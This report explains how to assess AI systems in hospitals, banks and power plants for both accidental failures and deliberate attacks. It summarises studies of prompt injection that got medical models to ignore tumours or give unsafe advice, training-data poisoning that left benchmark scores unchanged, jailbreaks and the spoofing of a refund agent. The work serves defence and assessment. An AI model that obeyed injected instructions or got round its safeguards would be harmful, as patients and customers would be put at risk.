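# Assessing AI for both safety and security in critical infrastructure, healthcare and finance

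## What safety and security mean for an AI system in use

Hospitals, banks and power companies use AI systems to read scans, approve payments and forecast demand. These systems can fail by accident, because of a flaw, an unusual input or a change in the world around them, or someone can make them fail deliberately. Roughly, AI safety deals with accidental harm and AI security with deliberate attacks, although researchers, companies and governments disagree about the boundary between the two. This disagreement matters in practice because an assessor who tests only for accidents can approve a system that a competent attacker could turn against its users.

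Suppose a hospital uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images as well as text, to write a first description of each scan. A patient with a tumour could go home untreated because the model overlooked it, or because someone put a line of text into the image telling the model to ignore a tumour it would otherwise have found.

In 2025, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* measured both safety and security failures in four general-purpose models. With ordinary prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed the cancer lesion in 22% of 54 readings. When the prompt also contained an instruction to ignore the lesion, it missed the lesion in 89%. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Anthropic's Claude-3.5, from 35% to 70% for its predecessor Claude-3, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to any current product.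 The pattern is more useful, because GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 were five points apart in ordinary use and 32 points apart under attack, and nobody could have predicted the larger gap from the smaller one.

### Basic terms

An accident is a harmful event that nobody set out to cause. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, leak information or act for someone else. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. For the scan reader, the hazard is a report that leaves out a visible tumour, whether a weak model or a line of hidden text caused the omission. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

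Assessors look for hazards as well as injuries, because many hazards lead to no injury. In 2026 *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a language-model adviser in African primary care and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Evaluators judged that clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of those cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in the other 48. A count of harmed patients would omit those 48 cases, though they are equally useful evidence about the tool.

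Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model receives in use moves away from the data it was trained on. For example, a model can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve an older population, even though nobody has changed the model. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Both can leave a hospital with a model that misreads a certain kind of scan, and the hospital may not be able to tell from the misread scans alone which one is the cause.

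Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in one stream, with no reliable way to separate them. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts in simulated consultations with commercial models. Some of the injected text cited fake meta-analyses and guidelines, and the resulting advice included drugs that US regulators class as unsafe in pregnancy.

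An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, rather than only producing text or scores. If a system only reads a scan and drafts a report, a doctor decides how to act on it and may catch an error. If the system can also cancel the follow-up appointment, the same error could lead to a cancellation that nobody has reviewed.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. For the scan reader, it might describe a person who can add files to the image archive but cannot see the model's code. Security specialists classify possible damage by three properties: confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from tampering) and availability (being there when needed). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies all three to AI. An attacker breaks confidentiality by recovering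 records that a model has memorised from its training data, and integrity by altering an input so that the model misreads it. Availability fails when a flood of dummy requests, or a few inputs designed to consume as much computing as possible, keeps doctors from getting an answer.

Prompt injection can damage any of the three. Qi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which injected text made Amazon's Q assistant produce links that sent the user's chat history to an attacker when clicked. Injected text can also give a model pointless tasks, so that it stops doing its real ones.

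### The checksum and the keyed code

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from computer networking to show why accidents and attacks need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message, m, over a noisy line, along with a checksum, S = CRC(m), which is a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public formula (CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check). Bob receives a message, m′, computes CRC(m′) and compares the result with S. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob can ask Alice to send it again.

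An adversary, Eve, could intercept Alice's message, replace it with her own, compute the checksum of the new text and send both to Bob. Bob's check catches nearly every accidental error, but it will pass all of Eve's forgeries because the checksum formula is public.

The remedy is a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where m is the message and k is a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Bob recomputes the code with the key and checks that it matches S. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot produce the matching code without k. Random noise also causes a mismatch, so the check detects both accidental and deliberate changes. It does not detect an error Alice made before sending the message, such as typing the wrong dose.

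Some AI safeguards work like checksums, which catch accidental errors but not deliberate tampering. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues accept that this training reduces accidental harm. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusals, still defeat it. Qi and colleagues think some critics are wrong to call the training worthless, because those critics judge one safeguard against two different problems, accidents and attacks. A hospital can rely on the training to handle ordinary requests.

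An AI system can pass a test even after someone has tampered with it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a language model's training data, at a level of 0.001%. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A hospital that relied on those scores alone to accept the model would not detect the tampering.

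### Where to draw the line

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. For them, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A medical model that misclassifies an X-ray because of an artefact in the image has a safety problem, whereas poisoning its training data to skew diagnoses or stealing patient records is a security problem. A survey of AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), makes the same distinction.

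Using intent to distinguish safety from security is attractive because it identifies the right methods to use, as the checksum example shows. But intent may be the last thing an investigator learns, and sometimes there is little to find. Qi and colleagues point to people who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 as an example.

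Qi and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. Khlaaf (2023) had made the same distinction in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, starting from the engineering of safety-critical systems. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a short version, in which safety is about systems harming the environment and security is about the environment harming systems. The paper proposes separate Chinese terms for the two ideas, which the single word *anquan* now covers.

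On this view, the hidden text in the scan causes both a security failure, because the attacker's words override the hospital's, and a safety failure, because the patient goes untreated. Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrail is itself a property of the system worth protecting, and that breaking it is a security failure even if it harms nobody. They expect the consequences to grow as models become more capable. Their argument responds to critics who dismiss jailbreak research because a jailbroken chatbot's advice on building a bomb is too naive to be dangerous.

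Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended, because a system can meet its specification exactly and still cause harm. For example, an ordinary requirement for an automated car is that it move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that reaches the correct lane every time by cutting in front of lorries does what its designers asked but is still unsafe.

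#### The four dimensions

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security on four dimensions, including what each field protects and its threat model. Safety research has mostly assumed that no adversary is present and has looked for inherent flaws, such as a badly specified goal or poor handling of unfamiliar inputs. Security research assumes that someone is trying to cause a failure.

Accidental faults are fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so past data can yield usable probabilities. Attackers, however, change their methods and look for the weakest point. A fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses may work every time for a person who has found it. Security specialists use the term exploitability for how easily an attacker could use a weakness, as opposed to how often it would appear by chance. Safety engineers therefore tend to reduce the average loss, while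 security engineers tend to reduce the worst loss that an adversary can force.

The last dimension is governance and liability. Older industries such as aviation already have separate arrangements for safety and security. Medical devices are the example closest to the scan reader. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for device safety when it issued guidance in 2014 to ensure that manufacturers also considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on device cybersecurity in 2022. Liability may also differ. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that shipped a model with no guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm, whereas a company whose users bypassed sound guardrails might not be liable, because the users' act could break the causal link.

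#### Society's tolerance and the owner's policy

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) asks who sets the standard for safety and for security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety aspects of standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Computer security means enforcing a policy whose owner divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

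Singhal derives three contrasts from these definitions. First, safety is accountable to society, while security is accountable to the owner of the policy. Second, safety belongs to the whole system, including its people and reasonably foreseeable misuse, while security often applies at a boundary around a single component. Third, safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work against an adversary who adapts has no such endpoint, so the owner has to choose when to stop. Singhal gives the example of a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The lock makes the gun secure, but a society where people do not fire guns at each other is safe because of laws, liability, training and norms more than the lock.

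Singhal directs the argument at the "safety frameworks" that leading AI developers publish for their own models. The developers set the thresholds and judge whether they have met them, so Singhal argues that, by these definitions, the frameworks are about security rather than safety. Singhal leaves open how well the frameworks work. The distinction also applies in hospitals, where an AI scan reader can stay within every limit its vendor has set and still miss more tumours than patients would accept. In regulated sectors, the distinction is probably less clear than Singhal suggests, because authorities also write security rules and a bank cannot simply choose its own.

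#### One word for both

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues cited the 2025 edition as an example of using "safety" in this broad sense, and the 2026 edition keeps that usage.

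Other sources treat one concept as part of the other, or the two as complementary. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) makes safety the overarching aim and treats security, meaning protection against adversaries, as a way to achieve it. Qi and colleagues mention a definition from the security community that treats safety as part of security. The network-equipment company Cisco (2025) treats the two as complementary in its AI framework, and adds accountability to the usual three properties when it defines security.

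Lin and colleagues concede that using "AI safety" broadly suits public debate, but the security half of its meaning can be lost without anyone noticing. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of the five in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, but these are consistent with their worry that experts may call for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, and officials used to the narrower sense may then write rules that leave attacks out.

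### One refund under four definitions

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) offers the rule that refunds above $50 require approval. Suppose a bank's customer-service AI agent works under that rule. A customer writes that a supervisor has already approved a $400 refund, and the agent pays it, but no supervisor had approved it. The customer may have misunderstood an earlier phone call or may be lying.

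| Dividing line | The customer was mistaken | The customer lied |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (Lin and colleagues) | Safety failure | Security failure |
| What needs protection (Qi and colleagues) | Safety failure: money lost, no attacker | Both: an attacker defeats the approval check, then the money is lost |
| Tolerated risk or owner's policy (Singhal) | Security breach; a safety failure only if the risk is more than society tolerates | The same |
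| "Safety" for both (Bengio and colleagues) | Safety failure, through malfunction | Safety failure, through misuse; also a security failure if the lie counts as technical interference |

The rule, the payment and the loss are the same in both columns. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* uses intent to classify the $50 limit as a safety or a security requirement. The answer depends on the source of risk one has in mind, and one cannot tell which it is from the wording of the rule. Under Singhal's definition, the customer's motive is irrelevant, because a breach occurs whenever the agent enters an unauthorised state.

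When the bank finds the payment in its accounts, it does not know whether the cause was a misunderstanding or fraud. If it assumes a misunderstanding, it may reword its messages to customers and remain open to the next fraudster. If it assumes fraud, it may block this customer but keep paying out to honest people who are confused. A payment system that released larger refunds only when there was a record in the supervisor's own account would have stopped the payment in either case, much as the keyed code protects against both random noise and an attacker.

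### Working definitions

From here on, AI safety means keeping an AI system from causing unintended harm. AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its functions from people who deliberately attack or misuse them. This distinction is close to that of Lin and colleagues. We use it because whether an adversary is involved determines which estimates and tests make sense.

Under these definitions, unintended harm from a system that works exactly as specified falls under safety, as Khlaaf would want. Deliberate misuse by an authorised user, such as a clerk who uses a bank's agent to commit fraud, falls under security, although Bengio and colleagues would also call it a safety matter. Neither definition settles Singhal's question of who decides how much risk is tolerable.

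The term "hazard" applies whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. A report that omits the tumour is the same hazard in either case, as is a refund issued without approval. Until the cause of an incident is known, both possibilities need investigating.

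## Listing what can go wrong, from both sides

An assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong, and whatever the list leaves out will probably go untested. To write the list, an assessor defines the system's boundary, names the losses that matter and works back from each loss to the hazards that could lead to it. The assessor then asks what could cause each hazard by accident and who could cause it on purpose.

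*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a short fictional assessment to practise on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies wrote the guidance for companies that use AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. In the example, a company considers using AI to detect potential failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, hoping to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

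The only risk the assessment lists is that the company could waste money by replacing equipment too early if the AI predicts badly. By CISA's own definitions, this is neither a safety risk nor a security risk, because CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety and "security" to mean protecting information and information systems. Other parts of the example are broader. The company must protect its data, log any access or change, and keep false alarms rare enough that operators do not tire of them. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA also warns about drift and about operators who miss something because the AI missed it. Still, a company that used the example as a template would start with only a financial risk on its list.

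### The boundary and the losses

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises engineers to draw the system boundary around the parts they have some control over. Nuclear plant engineers, for example, can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, but not the wind that might carry it to a city.

For the generator, that boundary should include the sensors, the store of past readings, the network, the model and the screen that shows its alarms. It should also include the operations team that schedules maintenance, the repair crew and the supplier that updates the model. If the system can order parts or shut the machine down by itself, the analysis should cover those actions too.

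Suppliers are easy to forget when listing what can go wrong. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that an operator may not know about external connections if the vendor does not disclose them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* describes a similar problem at plants that rely on an "air gap", or separation from the public internet, because contractors who maintain specialised equipment need live data from it and generally get it over the internet.

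Next come the losses. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything of value that stakeholders would find it unacceptable to lose, including money, reputation and sensitive information as well as lives. Managers may need some help here. Stuart Madnick, one of the MIT researchers, says that companies often have trouble identifying their "crown jewels" when his team asks. A reasonable list for the generator would be:

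- L-1: injury to people
- L-2: damage to the generator
- L-3: loss of power
- L-4: money spent on needless maintenance
- L-5: disclosure of sensitive operating data

CISA's example lists the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners as key stakeholders, but not the customers who use the power. If one of those customers is a hospital, L-3 could be much worse than it would look in the owner's accounts.

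### Working back from losses with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a problem on a car ferry in Washington state, where every component worked as its designers intended. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

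STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst lists the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, and it must lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. For the generator:

- H-1: the generator keeps running with a developing fault (L-1, L-2, L-3)
- H-2: the generator is out of service although it is sound (L-3, L-4)
- H-3: people without authorisation can read the plant's operating data (L-5)

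"The model misses a fault" is a cause of H-1 rather than a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who listed it as the hazard might never consider that operators could ignore a correct warning.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back. Here the operations team orders maintenance and the crew carries it out. The team gets back sensor readings and the AI's forecasts, which it uses to form a belief about the generator's condition. Leveson and Thomas call this belief a process model. Many accidents in their examples begin when a controller, human or software, has a process model that does not match reality.

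In the third step, the analyst takes each order and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- The team does not order maintenance while a bearing is failing (H-1).
- The team orders the replacement of a sound part (H-2).
- The team orders the right work at the wrong time, such as after the fault has become dangerous (H-1).
- The work stops too soon, so that the generator returns to service half repaired (H-1), or goes on too long (H-2).

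The only risk in CISA's example is premature replacement, which falls under the second possibility, or the third if the part was wearing out anyway. The example leaves out the other entries, including all the ways to hurt someone. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but this only means that every unsafe order fits into one of them. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make an order unsafe, and can miss some.

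The last step is to explain how each unsafe order could come about. Suppose the team does not order maintenance while a bearing is failing. It may believe the generator is healthy because the AI gave no warning, and the AI may have given none because a sensor had drifted out of calibration. Or the team may have seen a warning but had no procedure for acting on it. The analyst also has to consider correct orders that had no effect, for example because they never reached the crew. Leveson and Thomas want each explanation written as a complete scenario, because analysts who only list causes, such as "sensor failure", tend to overlook combinations of them.

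### Asking who would attack

Threat modelling is the corresponding procedure in security. In *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto published by a group of practitioners, a team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it and whether it did a good enough job. For the first question, course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison has the team identify the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries, which are the places where data or commands pass between parts with different levels of trust. The supplier's connection to the generator crosses a trust boundary.

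To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended to all of Microsoft's product teams. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, which could affect the generator as follows:

- Spoofing: an intruder poses as the supplier's engineer.
- Tampering: someone alters the vibration readings.
- Repudiation: an employee changes an alarm threshold and later denies it, and no log can settle the matter.
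- Information disclosure: an outsider copies the operating data.
- Denial of service: a flood of traffic stops readings from reaching the model.
- Elevation of privilege: an account that should only be able to view forecasts gains the power to change the model.

*Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how the company turned the checklist into a procedure that non-experts could use. A team draws a diagram of how data flows through the system, then applies STRIDE to each element.

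Some of these threats have accidental counterparts. The generator's AI could clog the plant's network with its own data collection, which would have the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. CISA's example limits data aggregation to 80% of the network's bandwidth to guard against this.

Going element by element makes the work manageable, but Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* acknowledges that a team that has dealt with every threat to every component still cannot prove that the whole system is secure. New threats often appear when systems are joined, because joining them tends to break their designers' assumptions. The generator's sensors might be an example, if their designers expected them to stay on a private plant network and the company now sends their readings to a supplier's cloud.

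### Joining the two methods

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose a combined method called STPA-Sec. They observe that safety and security professionals both try to prevent losses but have shared few of their recent advances. Security analysts usually treat the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. Young and Leveson instead ask how the system got into a state that a threat could exploit, and they want security specialists, operations staff and experts in the field to work on this together.

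The team draws the same control structure and looks for unsafe orders in the same way as in ordinary STPA, though it can include losses such as leaked data from the start. It considers the adversary at the fourth step, when it explains how an unsafe order could arise. In Leveson and Thomas's version, the team asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn each piece of feedback and each command. It also asks whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the controller's decision rules, or could interfere with the physical process directly.

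Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the controller has not detected the touchdown. This could happen by accident if the wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly, if a filter delays the speed signal or if a sensor fails. An adversary could cause the same failure by faking the speed signal, delaying it with a denial-of-service attack or cutting power to the sensors. Leveson and Thomas list all these causes under one scenario, so whoever designs the remedy sees them together.

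STPA-Sec shows an analyst where interference would matter, but its main gap is that it gives little help in judging who could interfere there, and with what skill and access. A threat model supplies that information. For the generator, it seems sensible to use STPA to find the feedback and commands that could lead to an injury, and then apply STRIDE to the components and connections that carry them.

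Shaharyar Khan, Madnick and James Kirtley at MIT applied their cybersafety method, which is built on the same theory of accidents as STPA, to a real power plant with a 20-megawatt gas turbine. In one scenario, an attacker disables the turbine's digital protection system and alters the software for the fuel valve, so that the valve stays open when it should close. If the turbine then suddenly disconnects from the grid, it spins faster than its design limit and breaks apart, which could injure people nearby.

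The researchers traced this weakness to an upgrade. The older control system had a mechanical bolt assembly as a backup against overspeed, but the new one relied on software alone. The upgrade made business sense because the mechanical device needed regular tests that put extreme stress on the turbine. The researchers still suggest bringing back the bolt, or at least considering a standalone electronic device. Such a device works separately from the control software, so it could stop the turbine whether a bug or an intruder had left the valve open. The case shows that this kind of analysis can find a serious weakness, but we cannot tell from it whether an ordinary threat model would have missed it.

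### A longer list for the generator

The table below extends CISA's example and lists an accidental and a deliberate cause for each entry. The last column gives the framing under which assessors would normally find the problem.

| What goes wrong | By accident | On purpose | Who would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature replacement (CISA's entry) | The model mistakes normal wear for a fault | Someone who profits from selling parts makes the model more sensitive | Safety; security only if the analyst asks who gains |
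| Missed failure | The training data had no examples of this fault | An attacker hides the fault behind healthy-looking readings | Safety for the accident, security for the attack |
| Drift | The company starts to run the generator differently | An attacker gradually shifts the data used for retraining | Safety; security would class the deliberate version as data poisoning |
| Alarm fatigue | Frequent false alarms teach operators to ignore them | An attacker sets off false alarms before doing real damage | Safety; security may see only a nuisance |
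| Altered sensor readings | A technician enters the wrong calibration | An attacker sends false values | Security; safety would find faulty readings, but not ones chosen to deceive |
| Exposed operating data | An employee uploads it to an outside AI service | An intruder copies it | Security |
| Compromised supplier connection | A faulty update arrives through it | An intruder uses the supplier's login | Security; safety might find the faulty update |

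CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan a more precise physical attack, so exposed data (H-3) can eventually lead to H-1. It also points out that readings that would normally be short-lived may persist inside a model trained on them.

The company's targets could hide a missed failure. A model that hardly ever raised an alarm would cut maintenance costs, perhaps by more than the 15% the company wants, and would look like a success until the generator broke down.

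### How lists go wrong

A safety list often assumes that no one has tampered with the inputs. Suppose the company worries that a vibration sensor might fail, so it fits a second one. As long as the two fail independently, they will rarely give the same wrong reading at once, and operators can trust a reading when both agree. But an intruder on the network that carries both signals can change them together, and the agreement then makes the false reading more convincing. The intruder would find it much harder to fake the sound of a bearing for a mechanic standing next to it. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, including their own senses.

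Security specialists can make the opposite mistake and consider only the asset. They might write "sensor data: protect integrity", add encryption and access controls, and treat the entry as finished without asking what happens to the mechanic if those measures fail. Qi and colleagues observe that people working on AI security sometimes pay less attention to the kind of harm that follows an attack than to protecting the system. Unless the list includes harms, the company cannot tell which entries matter most. Tampering with vibration readings and tampering with old invoices are both failures of integrity, but only the first is likely to injure anyone. If the list covers only data, nobody has a reason to propose a mechanical backup either.

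Other lists fail because the assessor drew the boundary around the model alone. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software did not show the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots kept braking, longer and harder than they needed to. Someone looking only at the pedals might buy stronger ones or blame the pilots.

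An assessor who looked only at the generator's model would test its forecasts against old maintenance records. The model could pass even if operators had stopped reading its alarms, or if the supplier's login had a default password.

### When the list grows too long

The usual objection to a joint analysis is that nobody could finish it. For example, a plant with 50 different orders, each of which could be unsafe in four ways, would have 200 entries to analyse. Five scenarios for each entry would make 1,000 scenarios. If each scenario needs both an accidental and a deliberate cause, the team has to list 2,000 causes, and a clever attacker may still think of another. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe order on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work.

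Leveson and Thomas's answer is to begin with a coarse picture and add detail only where necessary. For example, an analyst can treat two or three pilots as one flight crew, and a climb as one action instead of a series of switches and levers. If there are more than about seven to ten hazards, they suggest combining some. Since every entry traces back to a loss, the team can also rank the entries by the losses they could cause and start with the worst.

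*A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) limits the work in another way, by starting from the system's mission. A self-driving vehicle on a motorway could harm far more people than one that collects produce on a farm, so the two need different security measures even if they share much of their technology. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

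I find this reply mostly convincing, although the evidence that STPA saves time and money is weak. Leveson and Thomas report that it took much less of both than older methods and found more scenarios, but they are promoting the method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details. A team that starts with a coarse picture can also miss problems, because it can only add detail where it already suspects one. In the MIT plant, a diagram that showed "overspeed protection" as a single box would have looked the same before and after the upgrade that removed the bolt.

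A joint analysis probably takes less work than two separate ones, since the two specialists can share the boundary, the losses, the control structure and the unsafe orders. The team still has to judge when to stop, and Microsoft advises repeating the process until the team is comfortable with the remaining threats. For the generator, a small team could begin with the three hazards and the order to carry out maintenance, and trace in detail only the scenarios that could injure someone or cut off the power. It could describe each of the other scenarios in one line, and return to them when the company changes the supplier, the sensors or what the AI can do by itself.

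## Estimating likelihood and testing for accidents and attacks

Each entry on the generator's list has an accidental cause and a deliberate one, and the assessor now has to judge how likely each cause is. Past data are a better guide to accidents than to attacks, so the assessor needs a separate measure of likelihood, and different tests, for each.

### Average loss and worst loss

The first quantity is the expected loss over the inputs a system normally meets:

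R = Σ p(x) · L(x)

The average loss per use is R = Σ p(x) · L(x), summed over every possible input x, such as a scan or a customer's message. Here p(x) is the probability that the next input in ordinary use will be x, and L(x) is the loss when the system handles x, measured in money, injuries or some other unit.

The second quantity is the largest loss an attacker can force:

W = max L(x), for x in A

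A is the set of inputs the attacker can produce under the stated threat model, and "max" is the largest loss over that set. The formula has no p(x) because the attacker chooses the input.

An odd phrase might make the bank's refund agent pay a $400 refund without approval. If honest customers use the phrase by chance once in a million messages, R is $400 divided by a million, or $0.0004 per message, and a bank that receives a million messages a year would lose about $400 a year. W is $400 for a single message, and a fraudster who knows the phrase and can open 500 accounts could take $200,000.

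If the bank adds a hard limit, the agent cannot pay more than $50 without a record of approval. The limit saves about $350 a year when measured by R, so it may not be worth building on that basis, but when measured by W it cuts what the fraudster takes from $200,000 to $25,000.

W depends heavily on A. If the attacker is a clerk who can edit the approval records, A is larger and the $50 limit no longer helps. A figure for W is therefore meaningless unless the threat model is stated.

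As Qi and colleagues describe, developers reduce R by collecting a large set of examples and training the model to lower its average loss over them. Reducing W is a minimax problem, in which developers try to minimise a maximum. One approach is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool the model and then train it on those inputs.

Real systems have too many possible inputs for anyone to calculate R or W exactly. With a representative sample, an assessor can put a statistical upper bound on the accident rate, but testing gives only a lower bound on W, set by the worst attack found so far.

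### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a hospital tests its scan reader on 3,000 representative cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

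This result is useful, but a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could still have almost 100 failures. If the test had found one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 1 in 630. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million tests with no failures.

The assessor also has to count the right cases, which for missed tumours are the scans that contain one. If 1% of the 3,000 scans show a tumour, only 30 can reveal a miss, and finding no misses in those 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

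These estimates do not apply when an attacker chooses the input. If none of the 3,000 scans tested contained hidden instructions, the model could pass every test and still fail whenever someone adds the right line of text. Testing another 30,000 ordinary scans would not reveal this weakness.

### Testing for accidents

The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 only holds for scans like those in the sample, so a hospital needs to validate a model at its own site, even if the model did well elsewhere. Suppose a model misses 1% of tumours on older scanners and 10% on a newer type. The same model would miss 1.2% of tumours overall at a hospital where 2% of tumour scans come from the newer type, and 6.4% at a hospital where 60% do, because p(x) differs between the two hospitals.

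Validation at a new hospital can establish the failure rate for its patients and equipment at the time of the test. That rate may drift later, so the hospital has to keep checking it.

Subgroup analysis looks for groups of patients for whom the model does worse than its average. The hospital often finds that it knows little about some of these groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients have a metal implant and the model fails on none of them, its true failure rate for such patients could still be almost 5%, about 50 times the ceiling for the whole sample. The remedy is to collect more such cases. The analyst should also decide in advance which groups to examine, because with 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look different by luck alone.

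In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but staff do not see its output, so it cannot affect treatment. The hospital compares the output with what doctors found. A silent trial can uncover problems that would not appear in a tidy set of archived scans, such as missing files, duplicate patients or a scanner that sends images in the wrong format. It cannot show whether doctors who see the model's advice will catch its errors or start looking less carefully. Published clinical evaluations vary in which of these tests they include, so a hospital should check what an evaluation covered before relying on it.

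All three tests can include an attack if somebody happens to tamper with a case during the trial, but they are not designed to look for one.

### What changes when someone keeps trying

An attack that works only 1% of the time is likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it enough times. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same arithmetic produced the ceiling on accidents.

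The number of attempts therefore belongs in the threat model. If the bank locks an account after five suspicious messages, the chance of success falls to about 5% per account. But with 60 accounts, the fraudster can still make 300 attempts. This calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. Some systems always respond to the same input in the same way, so repeating a failed attack is useless, but an attack that has worked once will work again.

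Average refusal rates can also overstate how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of test requests for disallowed help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent attempt, an attacker would need six tries for a 95% chance of success against the older model and 34 against the newer one. This is an improvement, particularly as OpenAI also monitors accounts and may notice someone who keeps trying, but it is much less protection than "91.5%" suggests to someone thinking about accidents. A real attacker would also start with the requests that worked, rather than pick them at random from the test set.

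Combining safeguards can give a similar false comfort. Suppose the bank has a second AI model review every refund, and each model misses 1% of improper payments. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same one in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. The general rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

For independent accidents, the last factor is 1%. It could easily be higher if the two models learned from similar data and tend to miss the same things. At 30%, they would let through 30 improper payments in 10,000 instead of one. An attacker can raise the factor to nearly 100% by writing one message that deceives both models, just as an intruder could alter the generator's two vibration readings together.

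### Testing with adaptive attackers

Many security tests replay a list of known attacks. If a filter blocks 490 out of 500, its 98% block rate doesn't measure how likely a real attack is to fail, because an attacker would read the same list and use one of the ten that got through.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack in response to it. Qi and colleagues point out that researchers judge AI defences in a more binary way than safety measures, because one successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit a defence, even if its average failure rate is low.

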